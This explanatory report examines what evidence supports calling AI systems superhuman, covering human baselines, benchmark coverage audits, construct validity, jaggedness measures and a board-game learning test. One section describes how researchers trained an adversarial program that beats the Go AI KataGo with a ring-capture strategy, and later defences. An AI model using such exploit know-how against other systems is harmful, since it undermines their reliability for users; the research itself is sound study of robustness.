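# Superhuman AI claims and the abilities that benchmarks do not measure

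## What does it take to call an AI system superhuman?

An AI system is superhuman at a task when it performs the task better than people do. AI systems have been indisputably superhuman at some games for years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Go programs overtook the best professionals about two decades later. More recently, researchers and companies have applied the word to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly because of their test scores in mathematics, programming and exam-style knowledge.

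A chess program only plays chess, so calling it superhuman is a claim about chess alone. A language model drafts contracts, writes software and gives advice on divorce, and tests measure only part of that range. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched a language model called Astra. The company's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of research-level mathematics, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. In the same announcement, OpenAI called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". How well the two scores support such a broad claim depends largely on the reasoning that connects them.

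### Benchmarks and baselines

Both tests are benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with each other or with people. Its tasks come from a domain, a family of tasks that draw on the same ability, such as competition mathematics or persuading a sceptic. Comparing AI systems with people also requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. Benchmark makers do not always have a human baseline, and sometimes publish an estimate of difficulty instead.

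Coverage is the share of the abilities named in a claim that its supporting tests sample. Tests with a single checkable answer cover only part of mathematics, since mathematicians also choose problems and decide which results matter. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, budget and training that testers use to bring out a system's best performance, and changing it can raise or lower a score substantially.

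Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between systems. In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI gives GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as the typical example. Six models from three companies score between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA in OpenAI's launch table.

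### Better than whom?

"Superhuman" has at least four meanings. It can mean that a system outperforms the average person, experts, or the best person in the domain, or that it is so far ahead of all people that no human could hope to compete, as with chess engines. The strict sense is better than the best people in a named domain, and anyone who intends a weaker comparison should say so, though few do. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes "superhuman" benchmark results as ones that exceed average human accuracy. The definitions of artificial general intelligence that AI companies publish are similarly loose. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, note that readers could take "human" in these definitions to mean the best person, a random person, an average, or humanity as a whole.

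Whether an AI system counts as superhuman depends on which humans it is compared with, as a competition that Epoch AI held at MIT in 2025 shows. About forty strong mathematics students and subject experts, in eight teams, had four and a half hours and internet access to solve 23 problems from FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of original problems by professional mathematicians. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that OpenAI's model o4-mini solved 22% of the problems, more than the average team (19%) but less than the best team (26%) and well below the 35% that at least one team solved. The model would presumably have easily outscored a random member of the public, though nobody ran that test.

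Each human figure is an imperfect baseline. Pooling gives people eight attempts to the model's one, while the team average understates human ability because no team had experts in all four of the advanced fields. When Epoch AI reweighted the results to match the difficulty of the full benchmark, the human figure rose to about 30% by the team average and 52% by pooling. A single problem separated o4-mini from the winners. The MIT result depends on all three of the parameters that Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds hidden in any phrase like "better than the average human": which humans, at which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort.

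### From a score to general superiority

An argument from a benchmark score to general superiority has three steps, and each needs its own evidence.

The step from score to domain treats a result on particular tasks as proof of an ability. It requires a baseline from the relevant people, tasks that sample the domain broadly, and construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability it is said to measure. Validity fails if, for instance, the questions were in the model's training data. Kearns also cites studies in which paraphrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem shifted scores drastically, though a change of names does not affect whether a person can do arithmetic.

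Test results in one domain support a claim about an untested domain only if there is evidence that strength in the first predicts strength in the second. That evidence has to come from AI systems. A first-rate mathematician can usually also follow a conversation and plan a house move, but this pattern reflects how humans grow up and learn, and it may not hold for language models.

The last step, to general superiority, requires comparing the system with people across enough domains to represent human ability, and a rule for the domains where people still lead. Fletcher and Khan treat parity in a single domain as evidence only of specialised competence. They point out that search engines have beaten every individual at recalling facts for at least a decade without anyone calling them generally intelligent. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab attempts a more ambitious comparison, placing human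 groups and AI models on one scale built from many benchmarks. Leading models outscore experts who had limited time, but the Lab applies this finding only to closed-ended tasks and expects harder tests to show that models do not exceed experts in every respect.

### The human comparison behind Astra's scores

FrontierMath Tier 4 has hardly any human comparison. The tier holds the benchmark's 43 hardest problems, two of them public, and OpenAI's exact figure of 97.6% fits 40 correct answers on the other 41. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the problems and the scoring but gives no human score. An earlier Epoch AI post, *FrontierMath Tier 4*, estimates that the problems can take experts weeks. It is quite plausible that no single mathematician could match Astra across so many fields, least of all at its speed, but nobody has measured this, and the claim is an inference from the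 problems' breadth and difficulty.

In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. OpenAI funded the benchmark and, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, had access to 28 of the first version's 48 private Tier 4 problems, along with their solutions. This raises the suspicion that OpenAI's models had an advantage on those problems, and results from the earlier model GPT-5.4 Pro do not settle whether they did. On Tier 4, the model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of the others. On the easier tiers, where Epoch AI had held back only some of the solutions, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant.

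ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, has a proper human baseline. It consists of 135 small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. For ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 458 members of the public came to a test centre in San Francisco and got one attempt at each game they saw. Scores depend on how many actions a player needs on each level relative to the human baseline. According to the technology news site The Decoder, that baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players when the benchmark launched in March 2026, and every frontier model the site listed scored below 1%. ARC Prize then changed the baseline to the median player who completed the level, so that one lucky run could not set the standard.

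Astra's 99.9% therefore means, roughly, that it used as few actions as a typical member of the public who completed the level. That is the weakest of the four senses, or a little above it, because the median excludes people who failed. However, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, at its highest effort setting, used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It might well beat expert puzzle-solvers too, but ARC Prize did not specifically recruit any.

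The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) states that humans can solve 100% of the environments, which means that at least two people solved each one. Like the 35% at MIT, this figure pools the results of different people. On the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) ended in a full solution.

Astra's score depended heavily on the harness, the software that passes the state of the game to a model and returns its moves. In ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes, Astra scored 62.7% at the highest effort setting. In a second harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, it scored 98.6% at that setting and 99.9% at a lower one. A tester with only the standard harness would have concluded that Astra fell well short of the human baseline.

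OpenAI's headline does not mention a third test, *FrontierMath Erdős*, in which Adamczewski and Bloom gave models 68 conjectures from the collection of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. All of them were open in August 2026. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. With one attempt and $300 per conjecture, a pre-release version of Astra resolved two, or 3%, and four other models resolved none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five, including a question that Erdős raised in 1931.

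The 3% score on the conjectures is better evidence of superhuman ability, in the strict sense, than the 98% on Tier 4, because no mathematician had settled those conjectures, whereas the makers of the Tier 4 problems already knew the answers. The 3% may even understate the model's mathematical ability, since a correct argument doesn't count until the model has written it in Lean. The test does not cover the choice of problems, as Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge, and they add that finding the right question is often the harder part of research.

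### Weak baselines in the early language benchmarks

Doubts about human baselines predate these models. Around 2020, systems began to beat the human scores on benchmarks of natural-language understanding (NLU), and some researchers declared the tasks solved. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined where those human scores came from. It focused on the reading test SQuAD and on SuperGLUE, a collection of ten tasks. The best systems beat the human baseline on six of the ten.

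On almost all the SuperGLUE tasks, systems answered the full set of questions while people answered only a sample, in one case 3% of it. Pay for the human participants ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and for some tasks the benchmark's creators had not disclosed it. The answer keys also contained errors. For one reading question, the key listed "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. A system can learn to reproduce such errors if its training data share them, whereas a careful reader is marked wrong. Overlap between training and test data can also inflate a system's score. On a different question-answering test, one model's accuracy fell from 76% to below 2% when neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data.

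Declerck and colleagues found no real evidence that the language models of the time were superhuman, but said they could not claim the opposite either, since nobody had run a fair comparison. Today's models are far more capable than the ones they assessed, but their method still applies. By its standard, the ARC-AGI-3 baseline is a clear improvement, while Tier 4 has no human score to audit.

### How KataGo lost

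Even a record of victories may not settle whether an AI system is superhuman. KataGo, a free program for the board game Go, had such a record. It learned by playing against itself, and it is stronger than programs that had won every game against top professionals. It searches ahead before each move, and the amount of search is measured in "visits". About 64 visits per move are enough to make it superhuman.

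Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. The adversary learned from games against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query the copy's network during its own search, but had no access to the network's weights. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Its strategy leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which the adversary then surrounds and captures. KataGo's estimated probability of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. The adversary otherwise plays badly and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

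KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training, and the original attack almost stopped working. A retrained adversary then beat KataGo again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences.

| KataGo version | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
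| 2022 network, no defence | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| December 2023, more such training | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
| May 2024, newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |

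The 91% came from a new attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones; the other wins all used some variant of the ring. Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, and the ring attack beat that too. The lower rates in the table suggest that more search and more training on past attacks help, but no defence withstood a newly trained adversary.

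KataGo is still far better than any human at ordinary Go, but it is not superhuman against an opponent who knows about the ring, a threat that human players can easily teach a novice to answer. Its high score does not establish superhuman ability across the whole domain, even though that domain is a single board game with fixed rules, because playing Go includes facing opponents the program had never met. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually fragile, and their result does not measure language models, but they chose KataGo because they expected it to be hard to exploit.

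### Beyond the tested domains

OpenAI's general claim that Astra is "most intelligent" goes beyond all of this evidence, though by less than it first appears, because it compares Astra only with other models and not with people. Even that ranking depends on the tests chosen. In OpenAI's own table, Astra scores below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge (57.2% to 65.0%), and on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (61.2 to 65.7). Epoch AI's *AI in math* ranks Astra first on Epoch's own general index, by 166 to 164, but behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that on simulated office projects lasting several weeks, Astra's analysis was better than its predecessor's but its presentation was worse. These uneven results are a reason to doubt that Astra's mathematics score represents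 its abilities in other areas.

The announcement also credits Astra with "unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment" in demanding professional work. Speed and accuracy have benchmarks, but for judgment OpenAI relies more on testimony from customers, including a legal software company that compares the model to a discerning lawyer. The testimony may be right, but benchmarks seldom cover abilities like judgment, and some of these abilities may exceed what human graders can assess.

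Without a good test, people can overestimate or underestimate a system's abilities. Professionals and enthusiasts used KataGo for three years without noticing its weakness, and the standard harness would have partly hidden Astra's strength at unfamiliar games. A model with Astra's mathematics scores could be a worse persuader than an ordinary salesman or a better one than any living politician, and no one could tell which from those scores.

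## Which abilities do benchmarks cover, and why those?

Kang and Aaron (2026), who work at Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, estimate in *Agentic Evaluations at Scale* that more than ten new AI benchmarks appear every day. But the benchmarks that AI companies commonly report concentrate on a few abilities, which do not include persuasion or long-term planning.

### An audit of six benchmarks

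*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared six benchmarks with a list from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a guide for makers of the most powerful models on meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. The list has 13 capabilities (things a model can do, such as finding security flaws in software) and nine propensities (things a model tends to do, such as making up facts).

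The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions. MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, supplies 59% of them, and BBQ, a test of social bias, supplies 30%. The other four benchmarks are Humanity's Last Exam, CommonsenseQA, TruthfulQA (which tests for popular misconceptions) and BIG-Bench Hard (tasks that were difficult for earlier models).

The researchers had too many questions to sort by hand, so they used a language model. Human experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions, and three models labelled the same sample. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to the experts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

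Gemini then labelled the whole collection. The shares below are averages over the six benchmarks, so that MMLU does not dominate them. They add up to more than 100% because a question can have several labels.

| Category in the Code of Practice | Questions | Average share |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 | 31.2% |
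| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Processing images, sound and other media | 9,502 | 7.9% |
| Long-horizon planning, forecasting or strategising | 851 | 3.0% |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 | 0.9% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge | 17 | 0.004% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |

Five categories had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automated AI research, collusion with other AI systems, and conflict or poor coordination with them.

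Some of the high counts reflect loose labels more than real testing. MMLU supplies most of the hallucination questions, but only because any wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination, even if the model didn't know the answer. "Reliability" is similarly vague, and Prandi and colleagues note that none of the six benchmarks checks whether a model gives the same answer on a different day. Google DeepMind released a test closer to measuring this in November 2026. Its 544 prompts test whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

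The planning count also overstates how much of planning the benchmarks cover. About two thirds of the 851 questions come from BIG-Bench Hard, and all six benchmarks consist of fixed questions. Such questions can test whether a model reasons well about a plan, but not whether it would stick to one for a month.

The measured coverage of persuasion depends heavily on how one groups the labels. Prandi and colleagues also combined the labels into four broad risks, and on that measure "harmful manipulation" has 88.2% coverage, far more than any other risk. Almost all of this comes from questions on hallucination and bias, and the 642 questions on manipulating, persuading or deceiving make up 0.4% of the total for that risk. A regulator who saw only the 88.2% figure might think manipulation was the best tested of the four risks.

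### What the audit leaves out

The judge is less reliable for rare categories than its kappa scores suggest. If its own counts are right, the experts' sample contained only two or three questions on persuasion, too few to show whether the judge labels them correctly. It also gave the label "tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways" to 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, an academic exam. This seems more likely to be a mistake by the judge, though Prandi and colleagues take it as a sign of the exam's foresight. Still, the imbalance in coverage is so large that even a fairly high error rate would not remove it.

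The choice of benchmarks matters more. Prandi and colleagues left out coding and mathematics benchmarks because they considered them less relevant to safety, so their percentages do not describe benchmarking as a whole. The omission also helps explain the zero for automated AI research, since programming is a large part of that work. They surveyed public documents from five large developers and found 23 commonly used benchmarks. Five of these test coding or mathematics, and none is devoted to persuasion.

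The audit also did not examine the tests that developers run on dangerous capabilities before releasing a model. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge these tests, some of which are confidential and run by outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The 17 questions in the table therefore greatly understate how much testing is done in that area. The private tests may add much less in other categories, but outsiders cannot easily check.

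### How well do benchmarks measure what they cover?

Counting a gap in knowledge as a hallucination is a failure of construct validity, and such failures are common. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed articles published at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search and a screening by a language model narrowed 46,114 articles to 522, and 29 experts picked out the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The experts recorded what each benchmark's makers wanted to measure, which tasks they chose, how they scored the answers and what they concluded.

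Many benchmarks test abilities that have no agreed definition. About 78% of the articles defined the ability they tested, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Researchers disagree, for example, about what "harmlessness" means. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers said it did.

Benchmark designers often choose tasks for convenience. About 38% of the benchmarks drew on human exams or other existing material, which can have hidden quirks. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on it would not predict how the model handles larger numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

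Only 16.0% of the articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty, without which a lead of a few points may be noise. Only 32.4% compared models with a human baseline, so about two thirds of these benchmarks could not, on their own, support a claim that a system is superhuman.

These percentages are approximate, because usually only one expert assessed each article. When two experts assessed the same 46 articles, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale similar to kappa). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some of the most influential ones. But nearly every article had at least one weakness. Some weaknesses, such as leaked questions, inflate scores, while others, such as a strict answer format, can make a capable model look weak.

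### DeepMind's list of human abilities

The EU's list concerns abilities that could make a model dangerous. A claim of general superiority needs a broader one, and Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose one based on research in psychology and neuroscience. The team, from Google DeepMind, divides human cognition into ten faculties:

- perception
- generation, meaning the production of speech, text, movements and other actions
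- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking
- executive functions, which include planning, resisting impulses and switching between strategies
- problem solving
- social cognition, the ability to interpret social situations and respond appropriately

To find a system's capability profile, researchers would give many unpublished tasks for each faculty to the system and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The profile shows what percentage of those adults the system outperforms in each faculty. A system in the 99th percentile on all ten faculties might still not be superhuman in the strict sense, since the sample may not include the best performers in any of them. Burnell and colleagues also call for further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions from such a result.

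Burnell and colleagues see large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026) add a fifth gap, executive functions, in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, a post announcing the framework. Persuasion relies heavily on social cognition, and planning is an executive function, so these gaps are consistent with the audit's low counts. Tacit judgment is harder to place in the framework. Burnell and colleagues do not treat creativity as a separate faculty, partly because the quality of a creative work is so subjective, and good taste in choosing a research problem is subjective in much the same way.

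A list of human faculties can also leave out strengths of AI systems. Burnell and colleagues expect these systems to have some cognitive processes that people lack, and no test based on human psychology would measure those.

### A contest to fill the gaps

In March 2026 DeepMind and Kaggle offered $200,000 in prizes for new benchmarks in the five neglected faculties. The nocode.tech opinion piece *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that the results came out on 1 June and that one of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It also reports that users of the forum Hacker News accused another winner of submitting AI-generated work.

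The blog post *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by one of Turn Bench's two creators, describes the benchmark, a set of simple turn-based games that won the prize for executive functions. In one type of game, the player either gathers resources directly or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them, and the goal changes partway through. In one such game, the model Claude Haiku noted that its farm could no longer be ready in time and called the decision to build it a critical mistake, but kept building. The other type consists of battles in which the player has to work out which creatures beat which, and the rules or the opponent's behaviour may change. Five human testers found these battles trivial, while some leading models struggled.

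Turn Bench isolates a weakness in planning that an exam would probably miss. However, its co-creator sees no reason to assume that a good score would carry over to real work. The co-creator says the games don't closely resemble real tasks and don't show that results hold up across different prompts and contexts. Five testers are also far too few for the kind of human baseline DeepMind proposes.

### Which jobs do the tests represent?

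Another way to look for gaps is to compare benchmarks with the work people do. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) covers 43 benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks. The researchers matched 72,342 tasks from these benchmarks to the domains and skills in O\*NET, a US government database of work activities, and compared them with 1,016 occupations. They note that even benchmarks designed around work lack a standard way to classify it, so it is hard to tell whether a test represents administrative support, for example.

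If the tasks were spread evenly, there would be about 71 per occupation, but benchmark makers tend to write about what they know. Kang and Aaron estimate that there are roughly 30,000 AI researchers and about 30 million software engineers, data scientists and other technical staff, a tiny share of the people AI is supposed to help. One exception is a Turkish engineer with 20 years' experience in wastewater treatment, who built a benchmark for that work after people ignored safety procedures and died in accidents. Kang and Aaron think AI companies had neglected the subject because it was not profitable enough.

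### Why coverage is uneven

The background of benchmark makers explains part of the pattern, but practical obstacles, mainly grading, probably explain more. A computer can check a number against an answer key or run a program to see if it works, at almost no cost. In Bean and colleagues' review, 81.3% of benchmarks scored at least some answers by exact matching, while 13.0% used human ratings. Free-text answers are more realistic but cost more to grade, and often no single answer is right. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, note that generative models can typically produce an almost unlimited range of outputs, with no well-defined correct one to compare them with. Kang and Aaron still rely on human experts to judge creativity in Kaggle's contests, and find that the experts often disagree.

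Long tasks are hard to benchmark even when the result is easy to grade. A reliable score needs many attempts, and a hundred one-minute questions take less than two hours, while a month-long project gives only one result a month. By the time it finishes, the developer may have replaced the model. Long projects also involve more chance events, so each result is less informative.

Cost has the same effect. To find out which models were better at poker, Kaggle had to run about 400,000 hands, each with several turns. Turn Bench has 800 scenarios, and its creators had to cut costs because models wrote long passages of reasoning on every turn. Their software ends a farm game early and awards a win as soon as the model switches to the right strategy. According to the co-creator, models that switched nearly always went on to win, so the shortcut probably changed few scores. But models earn many of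 the points on this test of planning before they have carried out the plan.

A realistic test of harmful persuasion would try to talk people out of their savings or into dangerous beliefs, and no ethics committee should allow it. Researchers can ask for consent and explain the deception afterwards, but people who know they are in an experiment may be more guarded or more compliant than usual. Kaggle tests deception without human subjects by having models play Werewolf, a party game in which some players hide their identity from the others. The results show which models are best at fooling other models, but people may be easier or harder to fool.

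A human baseline adds further expense. ARC Prize brought 458 people to a test centre to play games that take minutes. A comparable baseline for a month-long engineering project would require dozens of skilled engineers to each spend a month on the same work.

Competition mathematics avoids nearly all of these difficulties. The questions are short, a computer can check the answers, testing harms no one, and thousands of people have already taken the exams. Tests of persuasion and long-term planning each face several of these difficulties.

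### When a test is also a training tool

Uneven coverage matters more because the features that make an ability easy to test also make it easy to train, so the tested domains aren't typical of a model's abilities. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeeded more likely. The checker can be the same kind of program that scores a benchmark. Developers then keep the methods that raise the score and build on them. Kang and Aaron write that without a score "we cannot hill climb", and they expect this to produce superhuman ability in some areas and mediocre performance in others.

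AI developers know which abilities the benchmarks test. Models with high scores may well be good at those tasks, but their scores are a poor guide to abilities that the benchmarks don't test.

Some direct evidence supports this loop. Prandi and colleagues point out that OpenAI included data from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, when it trained GPT-4. Bean and colleagues observe that once a benchmark is popular, new techniques come to suit it specifically, even if every developer acts in good faith. They also cite work in which models did significantly worse on newly written questions similar to those in GSM8K, probably because the originals had leaked into the models' training data. Part of the gain on GSM8K therefore did not carry over even to other school arithmetic.

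The broader pattern of progress also fits this explanation. Bengio and colleagues report that progress increasingly comes from techniques applied after a model's initial training, with especially large gains in mathematics, coding and autonomous operation. As of their February 2026 report, leading systems still had trouble counting objects in an image and recovering from basic errors in long tasks. This evidence is limited, because developers also have commercial reasons to work on coding, whether or not it is easy to grade. Progress is also visible only where someone measures it, so models could have become much more persuasive over the same period without any benchmark showing it.

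The strongest reason to doubt that the loop produces only narrow skills is transfer, in which training on one kind of task improves performance on others. A model that learns to check its steps in a proof might also check the steps in a travel plan. One user, the co-creator of Turn Bench, has the impression that recent models more often look for evidence after making a claim, and partly credits techniques that give them more computing power to reason before answering. Prandi and colleagues cite more systematic research in which models' general capability and scale often accounted for high scores on safety benchmarks, as one would expect if abilities tend to improve together. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 six months after leading models had scored below 1%, which could also be a sign of transfer because the games are meant to be unfamiliar. But a computer can score those games, so developers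 could have trained on similar ones, and the scoring method changed between the two results.

Poker is easy to score, but Kang and Aaron report that some newer models play it worse than older ones because they are more averse to risk. In those models, the increased risk aversion outweighed the general improvement in reasoning.

Training can also strengthen persuasion, an ability that hardly any of the common benchmarks measure. Besides automatic checkers, developers use people's ratings of a model's answers, and raters may prefer an answer because it sounds convincing. If so, training a model to be helpful also trains it to persuade. Models also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of which is meant to persuade.

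## Does strength in tested domains predict strength in untested ones?

Psychologists have known for more than a century that a person who does well on one mental test will probably do well on others, even when the tests look different. How well a language model's mathematics score predicts its skill at persuasion or planning depends on whether the same is true of models, and the evidence is mixed. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, but the same models fail at things that most people find easy.

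These observations are compatible because a new model can beat its predecessor on nearly every test and still be excellent at some tasks and poor at others by human standards.

### An index of jaggedness

Jaggedness is how unevenly a system's abilities compare with human abilities. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a way to measure it. Because individual people's abilities are also uneven, the method compares a model with the average of many people.

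The calculation starts with the model's score in each domain. Subtracting the human average and dividing by the human standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread, gives a z-score. This is the number of standard deviations by which the model beats or trails the average person. Morris and colleagues cap it at 3 in either direction, so that one enormous lead doesn't swamp the rest. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the capped z-scores across all N domains:

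J = √( [(z₁ − z̄)² + … + (z_N − z̄)²] / N )

Here z̄ is the average of the z-scores. J is 0 when a model is equally far ahead of people, or equally far behind them, in every domain, so even a system that does very badly in all of them can have a J of 0.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two Google models and two benchmarks, the 2025 AIME (an American mathematics competition) and ARC-AGI-1 (a set of visual puzzles). Gemini 2.5 Pro solved an average of 13.2 of the 15 AIME problems. The human mean was 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so the model's z-score is (13.2 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1 it scored 41% against a human mean of 64.2%, a z-score of −1.02.

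| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With two domains, J is half the distance between the two z-scores. J fell from 1.50 to 0.91 because Gemini 3 Pro improved more in visual reasoning than in mathematics, where it was already strong.

Morris and colleagues call this a simplified scenario, and two domains prove very little about a trend. If both models were also two standard deviations below the average person in a third domain, the index would rise slightly, from 1.70 to 1.76, because the newer model's performance elsewhere would have moved further from a weakness that had not improved. The choice of domains can therefore determine the direction of the trend.

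Saturation also pushes the index down. A perfect score corresponds to a z-score of 2.50 on AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, so a model with perfect scores on both would have an index of 0.47. As models approach perfect scores on these two tests, the index approaches 0.47, regardless of what happens to the abilities that neither test covers.

The human baselines also differ. Morris and colleagues describe the mathematics baseline as expert, while the puzzle baseline comes from a more general sample. If the mathematics baseline were ordinary adults instead, both models would probably reach the cap of 3 in mathematics, and their indices would then be 2.01 and 1.26. The downward trend would remain, but both models would look considerably more jagged.

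### From GPT-5's memory to a board game

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence as matching or exceeding "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities to divide cognition into ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception. It then adapts psychologists' tests for people to AI systems, with each domain counting for a tenth of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27%, and its successor GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%.

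GPT-5 did well in domains that depend on knowledge and badly in others, above all in long-term storage of new memories. The total score does not show this unevenness, because a system at 57% in every domain would get the same total as one with full marks in five domains and 14% in each of the others. Because the domains have equal weights, a system that could store no new memories could still score 90%.

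Epoch AI has since tested models newer than GPT-5 on a related ability, learning from experience, by having them play the board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly. Players explore a wilderness and pursue objectives, 21 of which count towards the score. Epoch AI chose the game because models are unlikely to have memorised something so obscure, and because it consists almost entirely of cards, so weak visual perception is not much of a handicap. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play the opening segment once.

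Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) gives the first results, from July. Three leading models played the segment up to 30 times, with access to the rulebook and encouragement to take notes. Their scores stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 objectives an experienced human player reached. They also made basic tactical mistakes, such as taking avoidable "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck. The day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue per round, and a player who moves at random takes 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each took 2.1 and did not get better at avoiding it.

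Even a strategy guide by an experienced player, which Epoch AI likened to an answer key, helped the models complete only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, though a more detailed guide later helped more. The models were already fairly good at short puzzle games, so the result looked like clear evidence that those skills did not carry over to learning a long, unfamiliar game.

In September, GPT-6 Astra's scores on EBR-bench jumped because it had learned to exploit a card that avoids much of the game's fatigue and travel. The best human player in Epoch AI's study had used the same card. Epoch AI banned it because the benchmark was meant to measure general learning, not the discovery of a single trick. According to Epoch AI's current description of the benchmark, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, leading models now outperform the median human on average and occasionally match the best human player.

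The human comparison comes from the 13 people who finished the study, out of 15 recruited through the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators. They had ten playthroughs and up to 60 paid hours. The group is small and unrepresentative, but its members had time to learn, which matters for a test of learning.

A model may score well because it was good from the start rather than because it learned, so Epoch AI compares its result after eight practice playthroughs with its result without practice. In July the difference was zero or negative. By October Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one experimental setting, and other leading models had gained two to three. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou describes Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

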